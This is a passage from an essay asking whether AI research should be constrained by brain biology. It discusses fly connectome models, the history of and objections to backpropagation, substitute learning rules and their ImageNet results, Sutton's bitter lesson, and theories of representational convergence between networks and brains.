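When Δ is 0.5, reading z has a cost of 8 and using one unit per point has a cost of about 5.3. When Δ is 1, the costs are 4 and about 4.6, so reading z has the lower cost. The two costs are equal when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. A researcher could tell which algorithm the network had learned by looking at single units, and Whittington and Dorrell hope to infer the brain's algorithms from single neurons in the same way.

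Jarvis and colleagues had already found a switch at exactly the same value of Δ by calculating which solution the network learns faster, without considering energy. So we can't tell from this example whether energy or speed of learning would matter more in a brain. Both algorithms also give the right answers on either side of the switch, so their energy use is a clue to which one a brain uses but doesn't show that the other would fail.

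### Which details can researchers ignore?

Whittington and Dorrell reluctantly guess that the details that don't affect the algorithm include ion channels, spikes, the rules by which connections change strength, dendrites, glia, gene expression and brain rhythms. They think cortical layers and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond) affect how the brain implements an algorithm but not which algorithm it implements. They admit exceptions, including neurons that compute with the exact timing of their spikes.

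The researchers' list covers what a trained network does and mostly leaves out how it learned. This explains why the list includes rules for changing connections, even though the researchers also say that exact backpropagation is implausible in a brain because learning there is local, meaning that each connection uses only nearby information.

Proponents describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". To test it, researchers would have to know both what a brain region computes and which algorithm it uses. For vision, they often don't even know what a region computes. Most of the argument so far is based on the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex.

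Bray, the Cambridge physiologist, thinks that models like these leave out far too much. In his 2011 essay *Brain vs. Machine*, he called it "fatuous" to represent a synapse, the junction between two neurons, with a single line of code. A synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and its structure grows and shrinks as the animal learns. He says the models also omit hormones, oxygen, blood flow and the years of development that a brain needs to mature. In a 2012 comment for *Nature*, published alongside those of Brooks and Hassabis, he added that mind and brain are not separate the way software and hardware are. If that is true, it may be impossible to take an algorithm from the brain and run it on something else.

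Bray shows that the models are incomplete, but not that the missing details change what a neuron computes. Replacing worn-out proteins, for example, could be as essential to a neuron as doping is to a chip, and just as uninformative about the algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell's evidence is also limited, because many of their successful models describe simple, well-defined jobs, such as keeping track of a direction, and simplified models may work less well for other parts of the brain. But Bray objects to claims about reproducing a brain. He agreed in 2011 that, sentience aside, machines might match human performance on any specified intellectual task within a decade, so his argument gives no reason to reject an AI design for being unlike a brain.

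The NeuroAI researchers behind *NeuroAI and Beyond* have a different list of details that matter. In the October 2026 draft of their paper, Fellous and colleagues argue that current AI is poor at acting in the physical world, at learning after training and at saving energy and data. They match these gaps with features of animals that AI mostly lacks:

- bodies and brains that evolved together
- prediction of the results of one's own actions
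- learning on many timescales, under the control of neuromodulators
- control spread over several levels
- circuits in which few cells are active and signals travel only when something happens

Neuromodulators are on this list, but Whittington and Dorrell expect them not to shape the algorithm. Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. A chemical that controls when an animal learns could matter a lot for building a robot that has to keep learning, but very little for explaining what a trained circuit is computing at one moment. Fellous and colleagues also infer a lot from the gaps between animals and AI. If animals have both an ability and a mechanism that AI lacks, the mechanism is a plausible cause of the ability, but engineers might get the ability some other way.

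### A test on the fly's visual system

Wiring looks like a promising source of constraints. To test how much it reveals, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a model of the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections from electron-microscope maps, which don't show how quickly each neuron reacts, what its resting voltage is or how strong any single synapse is.

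Lappalainen and colleagues reduced the number of unknowns by assuming that neurons of the same type behave alike. That left 734 values to find, where a model without the wiring data would have needed well over a million. They found them by training the network with backpropagation to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. They trained 50 models this way, which had the same wiring but ended up with different values.

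The models were trained without recordings from living flies, so the team could test them against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to increases or decreases in light. They also identified two well-known groups of neurons, T4 and T5, as motion detectors. Getting both results required the real wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring but random settings, the models still predicted the preference for light or dark but did badly on the direction of motion. Models that learned the task but were given only which cell types connect to each other predicted neural activity poorly.

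This is strong evidence that a wiring map can reveal a lot about how a circuit works when researchers also know what the circuit is for. It probably helped that most neurons in the circuit connect to only a few others. In a separate simulation with networks that read handwritten digits, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activity from the wiring and the task. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the true activity when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they also had rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density they tested.

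But the 50 models did not all detect motion in the same way. One type of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in a real fly. It did the same in one group of models, but in another it responded to downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The upward group had the lowest average error, 5.297, compared with 5.316 for the downward group, which is less than half a percent higher, and 5.357 for the third group. In the downward group, two of the cell types that feed the T4 neurons had swapped their preferences for light and dark.

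### Why different circuits can behave alike

A network's behaviour depends on many values at once, and a change in one can cancel out a change in another, as a stronger second weight made up for a weaker first one in the two-weight chain. This also happens in models of real nervous systems. Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit that produces a repeating pattern of bursts called the pyloric rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* presents 100 models of this circuit with different settings and similar output.

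Knowing the brain's wiring does not settle which algorithm it runs. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained one network to copy the activity of another that had the same connections but different cell properties. They found that the connections often weren't enough to determine the activity, but that adding recordings from a few well-chosen neurons could be. The wiring map may also contain errors. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) report that reconstructions of the fly's direction circuit can differ from each other about as much as individual flies do, and that these differences can stop a trained model from working.

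The fly models also give a rough estimate of p, the share of working designs that fit a given fact about the brain. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured the preferred direction of eight types of T4 and T5 cell in each of the 50 models. Only 190 of the 400 directions were within 45 degrees of the real fly's, compared with about 100 expected by chance. For this kind of fact, p is therefore only about one half, even among networks that have the fly's wiring and have learned the fly's task. It rises to about 64 percent in the ten models with the best original scores, which suggests that better networks are somewhat more like the fly. Lappalainen and colleagues found a similar trend and suggested using task error to pick out the realistic models. But according to Dhawan's summary of *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (Karaneen, Schomburg and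 Chklovskii, 2026), which retrained sets of these models, similar task performance did not reliably identify the realistic ones.

Designs without the fly's wiring can still do the task, though they have no T4 cells to check. Dhawan trained ordinary convolutional networks on the same task. The smallest had the same number of adjustable values as the fly model and its output stage combined. Its average error was 1,099, compared with 1,133 for ten of the fly models and 1,210 for a program that always predicts no motion. The comparison is rough because the networks differed in several other ways, but the fly models had the advantage of more training and may have seen some of the test scenes.

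Some facts about wiring are much better constraints. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) tested the fly's direction circuit with 400 combinations of unmeasured cell properties. In 42 percent of them, the circuit with its real wiring could hold the bump of activity that stores direction, while a fully rewired circuit never could. A network of neurons that stores direction this way apparently needs something like the fly's ring-shaped wiring. But a ship's computer can store a heading as a number, so it doesn't need such a ring.

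The result was less clear for the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. Liu found that the real output wiring outperformed a shuffled version by nine percentage points when each could use its best settings. When Liu allowed only settings that agreed with physiological data, the real wiring did worse by the same margin. Liu then matched the mix of active cells to what imaging studies imply, and the model with real wiring learned in only 1 of 120 trials, while two shuffled versions learned in about 30 percent. Flies can learn smells, so the fault is probably in the model. It may leave out a form of inhibition that affects cell types differently, which would support Bray's general warning about missing detail.

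Liu also showed how a comparison of this kind can reject a design that works. Rotating every connection in the fly's motion circuit by 180 degrees produces a network that handles an upside-down film exactly as the original handles an upright one. With its output stage adjusted to match, its error can come within about 0.07 of the original's 5.25. But when Liu gave the rotated network the settings that suited the original wiring, its error was 7.01, worse than the 5.77 for predicting no motion. A network with scrambled connections scored 5.74, and the rotated network ranked below it even after 20,000 rounds of retraining. Liu knew that the rotated network could do better only because the circuit's geometry supplied a solution in advance, which researchers testing an unfamiliar design would not have.

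## Would the biological test have rejected methods that work?

Backpropagation is the best historical case for judging the biological test. Scientists objected to it soon after it became popular, but engineers went on to train nearly every powerful neural network with it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the algorithm in 1986. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, complained that most of the new neural nets were "unrealistic in important respects". He also wrote that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021).

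That was a claim about the brain, and Crick did not turn it into a rule for engineers. In an interview on the site Web of Stories, he said he expected brain-like computing to become increasingly useful, but that nobody could know in advance which approaches would succeed. The veto is therefore a hypothetical in which AI researchers in 1989 reject every method that neurons seemed unable to carry out.

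### The objections to backpropagation

Later accounts that cite Crick's article list several objections to backpropagation, the best known of which is the weight transport problem. As in the earlier two-weight chain, correcting one weight requires the exact value of the next. In a brain, that value would be the strength of a synapse further along the pathway, which a neuron has no known way to access. Brains have many feedback connections, but each would have to match the strength of the corresponding forward connection, even as that strength changed.

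A related objection is that the errors backpropagation sends backwards change the weights but not the activity of the units. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, point out that no known feedback mechanism in the brain works like this, because feedback between neurons affects their activity. The errors must also be able to take either sign, and a neuron can't fire at a negative rate.

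Timing is another difficulty. The algorithm runs forwards to produce an answer and then backwards to calculate corrections, using the signals from the forward run. A computer can store those signals and wait, but an animal keeps receiving new input. Bartunov and colleagues knew of no straightforward evidence that the brain separates the two phases.

Backpropagation also has to be given the right answer, because it measures error by comparing the output with that answer. The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that nothing in the brain tells each neuron in the motor cortex whether it should be on or off.

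Some weaker objections apply to artificial networks in general. One is that they violate Dale's law, which says that a real neuron typically either excites its targets or inhibits them. An artificial unit can do both. The law turned out to be easy to satisfy. Etter describes networks that obey it and train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that the inhibitory units keep the excitatory signals within a standard range.

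### What a veto would have cost

Researchers who gave up backpropagation in 1989 would have had little to replace it with. Neuroscientists' main theory of learning was Donald Hebb's 1949 rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. Hebb's rule is local, so it passes the biological test. It explained some limited kinds of learning, but it provided no direct way to adjust connections deep inside a network to correct the network's mistakes.

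Backpropagation solved that problem. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning rules, sorted 32 combinations of network design and training method. Half of them, including the transformer, calculate the exact gradients of the network's overall error, which are the slopes that backpropagation uses. Another seven approximate these gradients or obtain them indirectly. The 32 are not a random sample, but the survey also found that nearly all of the largest demonstrated systems belong to these two groups.

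Part of backpropagation's lead may come from the effort people have put into it. Al Mubasher and Awad note that mainstream chips are best at large, regular batches of arithmetic, which suits backpropagation but not scattered local updates. Engineers have also spent decades designing networks that train well with backpropagation. A biological veto would have sent some of that effort elsewhere. Nobody knows what it would have produced, but the results of decades of research on biologically plausible substitutes give some idea.

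### How a brain might approximate backpropagation

Defenders of backpropagation reply that the objections apply only to the literal algorithm. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) argues that feedback connections could change neurons' activity, and that differences in this activity could give each synapse a usable estimate of its share of the error. The brain would then get much of the benefit of backpropagation without a separate channel for errors.

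The simplest substitute, feedback alignment, deals only with weight transport. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published it in 2016. It replaces the copied weights with random numbers that never change. In the two-weight chain, it works like this:

1. The output is again 3 instead of 5, and the second weight moves from 3 to 3.02, just as it does with backpropagation. This correction uses only information available at the connection.
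2. For the first weight, backpropagation would multiply the error's slope, −2, by the second weight and then by the input, 2. Feedback alignment uses a fixed random number, b, in place of the second weight. If b is 1, the slope is −2 × 1 × 2 = −4, and the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.54.
3. The next output is about 3.26. Backpropagation would have reached 3.74, but the change is in the right direction.

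The network still learns when b has the wrong sign. If b is −1, the first weight initially moves the wrong way and the output gets worse, falling to about −6.4 after 17 corrections. By then the first weight is negative, and the ordinary correction to the second weight is pushing that one down too. At the 24th correction the second weight also turns negative. It now has the same sign as b, so the corrections to the first weight point in the right direction. After 30 corrections the output is 4.7 and still approaching 5. The method is named for this alignment of the forward weight with the random feedback.

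In a large network, feedback alignment needs the forward weights to align only roughly with the random feedback weights. This works well on simple problems, but rough corrections are less efficient, so deep networks need much more data. The method still sends positive and negative errors through a separate channel.

Other rules are designed to work without that channel. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the prediction errors drive changes in nearby connections. Beren Millidge, who studied these networks at the University of Edinburgh, told Quanta Magazine that their corrections can come extremely close to those of backpropagation. However, the layers have to exchange signals many times for each input, and an animal under attack can't wait for 100 rounds. Equilibrium propagation, from Yoshua Bengio's team, uses a network with two-way connections.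 The network settles, its output is nudged towards the right answer, and it settles again. The difference between the two settled states provides the information needed to find the gradient.

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) proposes a version of this idea that also explains where the correct answer comes from. In each cycle of about 200 milliseconds, the cortex predicts what will happen next and then receives a signal of what did happen, which serves as the correct answer. Two-way connections spread the resulting change in activity through the cortex, and a synapse strengthens if activity rose between prediction and outcome and weakens if it fell.

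O'Reilly describes a recent experiment in which Jang and colleagues tested the last step on pairs of neurons in a laboratory preparation. They stimulated both neurons at 25 or 50 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or the other rate for another 100. Going from 25 to 50 strengthened the connection, and going from 50 to 25 weakened it. A steady rate had no net effect, even at 50, where Hebb's rule would predict the most strengthening because the neurons were most active. This is good evidence that a synapse can respond to a change in activity over time, but it doesn't show that a living cortex supplies the right changes to the right synapses. O'Reilly's conclusion that only this theory gives a sufficient account is therefore premature.

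A strict veto on backpropagation in 1989 would have been a mistake whether or not the brain does something similar. If the brain does nothing like backpropagation, the objections of 1989 were correct, but the method works anyway. If the brain approximates it, the objections concerned the physical implementation, and a veto would have meant applying them at the wrong one of Marr's levels, to reject an algorithm close to the brain's own. Researchers in 1989 could not tell which case was true.

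O'Reilly reverses the test by using success in AI to rule out theories of the brain. O'Reilly argues that backpropagation is the only learning method shown to produce such powerful networks, so a theory of the cortex should have to explain how neurons approximate it.

### How well do the substitutes scale?

In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues ran the first large test of the substitutes, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet). Along with feedback alignment, they tested difference target propagation, which sends back a target activity for each layer instead of an error. It finds the targets with a second set of connections that learn to reverse the forward ones.

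The team chose network designs that suited target propagation and then tuned the training settings separately for each method. In most of these networks, each unit took input from a small patch of the image and had its own weights. The team also trained a standard convolutional network, whose units share weights. The table gives the percentage of new images that each network got wrong. For target propagation, it gives the result from the better of two training schedules.

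| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, shared weights | 1.01 | 31.87 | 63.93 |
| Backpropagation, separate weights | 1.17 | 32.41 | 71.43 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.26 | 37.44 | 93.08 |
| Difference target propagation | 1.46 | 39.47 | 98.34 |

On digits, the substitutes were almost as good as backpropagation, but on ImageNet, target propagation did little better than guessing, which would be wrong 99.9 percent of the time. This version of target propagation still used backpropagation for the next-to-last layer. When the team removed that step, the error rose to 45.66 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.28 percent on ImageNet. They thought it was too early to rule out such methods for ImageNet, since better tuning or different architectures might help.

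Some later methods did much better. Al Mubasher and Awad report that Weight Mirror, a 2019 method, trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet to an error of 23.4 percent, compared with 22.9 percent for backpropagation. Weight Mirror's feedback connections learn to match the forward ones without copying them. Product feedback alignment (2024) came within 0.4 percentage points of backpropagation on an 18-layer network. Engineers could therefore almost entirely work around weight transport, the most famous objection, at least for image recognition. Both methods still send errors back through the network.

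The latest work also tries to avoid passing errors through the layers one at a time. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through fixed random connections. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces each set of random connections with a small helper network that learns to predict the right answer from the layer's activity. The helper's slopes convert the output error into a correction for that layer. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 0.72 percent with random connections to 66.27 percent, compared with 73.58 percent for backpropagation. A 32-layer convolutional network reached 61.28 percent, compared with 69.22 percent for backpropagation.

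But Lin and colleagues divided each ImageNet network into only three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation inside them. On CIFAR-10, the 32-layer network reached 81.53 percent accuracy with 16 blocks, 85.36 percent with four, and 92.23 percent with full backpropagation. Each helper also uses its own exact weights to calculate its slopes, so a little weight transport remains. The method has a practical advantage unrelated to biology, because the layers can update in parallel. In the 32-layer network, the backward step took 0.78 milliseconds instead of 3.45.

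Rules that send no error back are much further behind backpropagation. Forward-Forward, which Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass and trains each layer on its own objective. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, its best ImageNet accuracy is 26.21 percent, compared with 76.21 percent for a standard network trained with backpropagation. A local rule based on dendrites has trained small transformers and is competitive with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, but only at that scale. As of August 2026, the survey found no strictly local rule that matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet task or on a GPT-style language model.

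How much the veto would have hurt research therefore depends on which objections researchers enforced. If they had banned only the copying of weights, they might have lost little in the end, though they would have waited 30 years for Weight Mirror. If they had also banned every backward error signal, they would still have no known way to train a large language model.

Comparing trained networks with brain recordings would not clearly have led researchers to a better rule either. Lin and colleagues found that networks trained with their method matched recordings from the prefrontal cortex more closely than networks trained with backpropagation, once both did the task well. But *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared convolutional networks with scans of human brains and found that a network with random weights could match the first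 visual area of the cortex better than one trained with backpropagation. Researchers who selected networks by that match would have chosen the untrained one.

### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Convolutional networks passed half of the biological test. Their basic idea came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings in the visual cortex of cats. In 1959 the two described neurons that each respond to light in one small region of the visual field, called the neuron's receptive field. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network, the neocognitron, on Hubel and Wiesel's work in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a practical successor with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits.

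In these networks, the units in each group have identical receptive fields, shifted to different positions. The receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel recorded were not identical. Some had long, narrow centres and others had large ones. Many were lopsided, and their widths ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

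Weight sharing is biologically inaccurate but very useful. A detector that looks at a three-by-three patch of pixels has nine weights. A convolutional network can reuse those nine at all 1,024 positions in a 32-by-32 image, whereas separate detectors would need 9,216. A shared detector also learns from every position at once. For the brain to share weights this way, many neurons would have to keep their synapses at exactly the same strengths, and Bartunov and colleagues say there is no evidence that they do.

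Their 2018 test gives a rough estimate of how much performance would be lost by ruling out shared weights. With backpropagation, separate weights raised the error by only about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, but by 7.5 points on ImageNet, and the networks took far longer to train. This loss is much smaller than the loss from giving up backpropagation, because networks with separate weights keep the small receptive fields and layered structure inspired by biology.

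### Transformers

The transformer's inventors did not derive it from a known brain circuit. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as surprisingly powerful but unlike the brain, because they have no internal dynamics and can't tell time. Designers also have to supply word order separately.

A transformer would have failed the strict test that Hole and Ahmad proposed in 2021. A standard language model doesn't keep changing its weights while people use it, and it has no sensors to move, so it lacks at least two of the six properties on their list.

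Neuroscientists and AI researchers have since proposed biological counterparts of the transformer. In 2022 James Whittington and colleagues showed that a transformer with a modified way of representing position is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus. The following year, another group described how neurons and astrocytes, a type of glia, might together perform the calculations in attention. These proposals make the transformer more biologically plausible, but they are weak evidence that the brain uses one. They also came too late to help anyone deciding in 2017 whether to build a transformer. Because a biological test depends on current neuroscience, a design that fails it may pass a few years later.

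### Do these cases also count against the mild version?

A single working design that conflicts with the brain is enough to refute the strict version, and convolutional networks are one. Hawkins could answer that the target is general intelligence, and that success on narrower tasks such as image recognition proves nothing about it. This answer is consistent, but it depends on systems trained with backpropagation staying narrow, which is much harder to defend now that large language models exist.

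Under the mild version, backpropagation would have remained a candidate and quickly gained priority, because researchers who hold this view count performance as evidence. By 1987 a network trained with backpropagation had learned to pronounce written English, and Crick's article cited that work. The transformer is a harder case because nobody could measure its performance before building one. Giving priority to brain-like designs might have delayed it, but nobody can now estimate by how much.

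Whether the test would have rejected backpropagation also depends on the size of the penalty for each conflict with a fact about the brain. In the favourable half of the earlier worked example, each conflict cut the odds that a design works to a tenth of their previous value. The four main objections to backpropagation would therefore have cut its odds to one ten-thousandth of their starting value, which in practice would have ruled it out. In the unfavourable half, each conflict cut the odds to four-fifths, so four would have left about 41 percent. The objections also overlap, since most of them follow from having a backward pass, so even the smaller penalty counts some evidence more than once.

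Researchers can't determine from these three cases which penalty is right, because the cases are famous for succeeding and nobody has kept a comparable record of failed designs that were unlike the brain. The cases show that working designs can conflict with facts about the brain, but the mild version of the test requires only that failing designs conflict with those facts more often.

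## Does AI need biological constraints at all?

A strict biological test would have rejected backpropagation, and many people conclude that AI research needs no biological tests at all. Some reason by analogy with flight, or from the differences between computers and brains. Others appeal to the history of AI, or argue that a hard enough task narrows the search on its own because few designs can perform it.

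### Aircraft do not flap

The best-known argument against biological constraints is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Birds proved that heavy things could fly, just as the brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but engineers who considered only flapping machines would have ruled out the fixed-wing designs used in airliners.

This is a good objection to the strict version of the test, but it doesn't show that engineers had nothing to learn from birds. Birds and aeroplanes both stay up by pushing air downwards with their wings. A bird's wings also drive it forwards, while an aeroplane uses a propeller or a jet for that. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist their wing tips to regain their balance, and the Wright brothers built gliders with wings that twisted for the same purpose.

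Engineers can tell which features of birds are useful for building flying machines because aerodynamics applies to both animals and machines. Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Without a theory of flight, someone who had studied only birds would have called wings essential, but balloons carried people into the air without them in 1783. AI researchers have no equally good theory of intelligence, so they can't yet say whether the brain's spikes, for example, are useful for intelligence in machines, as wings are for flight, or can be left out, as feathers can. Rejecting a design because it has no spikes is therefore risky, but the analogy doesn't show that spikes are useless.

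### Different machines suit different methods

Shashua gave a more specific reason to expect machines to work differently from the brain, in the same 2012 set of comments as Brooks and Hassabis. A computer has far more short-term memory than a person, and its disks can hold practically unlimited data. Shashua thought such large differences require different strategies. IBM's Watson, for example, needed terabytes of reference material to beat human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The brain has ample processing power, which Shashua put at 10 to 50 petaflops (up to 50 million billion operations a second), as much as hundreds of thousands of the best desktop processors of the day.

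Shashua was right that machines would keep learning from far more data than people do. But he also contrasted the brain's successive layers, which work in parallel, with the usually flat structure of computer systems. The most successful systems since then have been networks with many layers, running on highly parallel chips. In 2012, rejecting a design because it conflicted with ordinary computer hardware would have been as unreliable as rejecting it because it conflicted with the brain. Shashua did not dismiss neuroscience, and he expected AI to grow "in leaps and bounds" if researchers closely understood the algorithms behind cognitive tasks.

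Brooks traced the habit of modelling brains and computers on each other to 1936, when Alan Turing based a theory of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Later researchers assumed that the brain computes in Turing's sense. Brooks doubted that a theory about functions of whole numbers could describe animals, which both respond to a changing world and change it over long periods. A social insect's behaviour, for instance, depends partly on the nest it is building with its siblings.

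Brooks thought the field was stuck and needed new models, but he proposed none. Later in 2012, researchers released AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom. It belonged to the tradition Brooks wanted to leave, which counts against his prediction. His warning about circular reasoning still applies to any network whose structure engineers borrowed from the visual cortex.

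### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He named two such general methods, search and learning. When computing power is fixed, building in knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it overtake the others.

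In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess objected that people don't play that way. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, methods that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much more computation.

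These cases count against building in rules that experts believe they follow, which Sutton called "how we think we think". Facts about neurons are not quite the same, because they come from measurement instead of introspection. Sutton also argued that the contents of minds, such as ways of thinking about space, objects and other agents, are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them. Temporal-difference learning is one of those methods. Sutton invented it, and neuroscientists have found evidence for it in the brain.

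On this reading, the lesson is compatible with some biological constraints but not others. Of the properties of the neocortex that Hole and Ahmad list, Sutton would want continuous learning, which is a property of the learning method, but would leave the system to discover reference frames, which are a way of representing space and objects. Convolution, which vision networks took from the visual cortex, is harder to classify. Sutton accepted it as part of modern deep learning, but it assumes that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. That assumption is a symmetry, and Sutton said not to build in symmetries.

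The lesson also depends on computing power continuing to grow. A robot that runs on a battery has a fixed supply of energy, and a learner that has used up its data can't improve much by processing the same data faster. In both cases, built-in knowledge may keep its advantage.

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel asked Sutton whether large language models are an example of his lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, in the form of text. He expected them to reach the limits of that text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. He also called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that might not hold for the next 70 years.

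Sutton defended this view partly with biology. He said animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, that "supervised learning doesn't happen in animals", and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. This comes close to using biology as a test, which language models fail. Patel answered that children imitate the people around them, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Sutton agreed about seal hunting but considered imitation a small addition to more basic kinds of learning.

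Sutton had another objection that doesn't depend on animals. He argued that a system that learns from experience can check its predictions against what happens next, but a language model in conversation has no goal that would make one reply right and another wrong. Patel pointed out that engineers had given models such a goal in mathematics by rewarding correct answers, and that these models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves.

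### What unconstrained systems can do

By late 2026 the unconstrained approach has a very strong record in language, programming and mathematics. Fellous and colleagues, who want AI to use more neuroscience, acknowledge in their October 2026 draft that language models pass professional exams, write and debug working code and solve open problems in mathematics. Language models have also helped research on the brain. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved theorems about why artificial networks resemble brains. They credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with identifying a concept they needed and suggesting the proof of an important lemma, and they verified the final proofs.

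These results show that AI can reach a very high standard in those fields without a biological test. They also weaken Sutton's objection to starting from human text, at least in mathematics. In physical work, by contrast, Fellous and colleagues say that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, starting by cracking an egg and separating the yolk. They predict that scaling up current methods probably won't close this gap, though they accept that it may well bring further gains.

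### Do hard tasks leave few solutions?

Defenders of unconstrained AI can also argue that if only a few designs can do a difficult task, training on the task rules out the rest, without anyone having to compare them with a brain first. This argument relies on the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins developed the principle to explain why artificial networks are useful models of the brain.

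Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, illustrate the principle with two tasks. The first is telling apart two simple shapes on a plain grey background, and the second is sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories. A huge variety of networks can do the first, so a network that succeeds at it may have little in common with a monkey's visual system. Far fewer can do the second. Since primates are good at recognising objects, a network that is also good at it is more likely to work as they do.

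Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A then has no more solutions than B, a principle they call a tautology. But a smaller set of solutions can be just as spread out. If the solutions to B are the numbers from 1 to 10 and the solutions to A are only 1 and 10, A's solutions are as far apart as any of B's. Similarly, balloons and aeroplanes are different solutions to the difficult problem of carrying people through the air. Expecting the remaining solutions to resemble each other therefore requires a reason beyond the principle itself.

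Yamins and Nayebi supply one for certain networks. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula turns one network's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if each unit in one matches a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. In the earlier example, two neurons represent x and y. A second pair that represents (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 is weakly aligned with the first, because linear formulas recover x and y from it, but not strongly aligned, because no single neuron in one pair matches a neuron in the other.

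A unit that turns negative totals into zero puts a bend in its output at the point where the total crosses zero, and a linear formula can't remove that bend. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after such a step, the bends have to fall in the same places, so the units that produce them have to match. Yamins and Nayebi prove that:

share of units that match ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of those units that a network of that design needs for the task. If a task needs at least 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80 percent of the layer's units match.

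Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if the final layers of two networks are weakly aligned and no layer contains redundant units, the earlier layers are strongly aligned too, except for a set of weights that a random choice would almost never hit. They conclude that, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable".

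No one yet knows whether brains meet the conditions. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. They leave this to future research, along with the possibility that training steers networks towards the exceptions. The pruning argument depends even more on another condition, that the final layers are close to equivalent on every input. Two networks with the same score don't meet it if they make different mistakes. For example, two strong chess programs that choose different moves could differ in every layer.

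### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader kind of convergence, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in which networks become more alike internally as they grow and improve, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They suggest this happens because pictures and text reflect the same world, so good models of either converge on the same statistical description of it. Yamins and Nayebi expect this similarity to be much weaker than the kind contravariance predicts, because it is between solutions to different tasks rather than different solutions to one task.

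*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, even with the human brain, "already overwhelming", though it notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging towards. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent trend comes from how researchers measure it. Several common measures give two unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of units in a layer relative to the number of test items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

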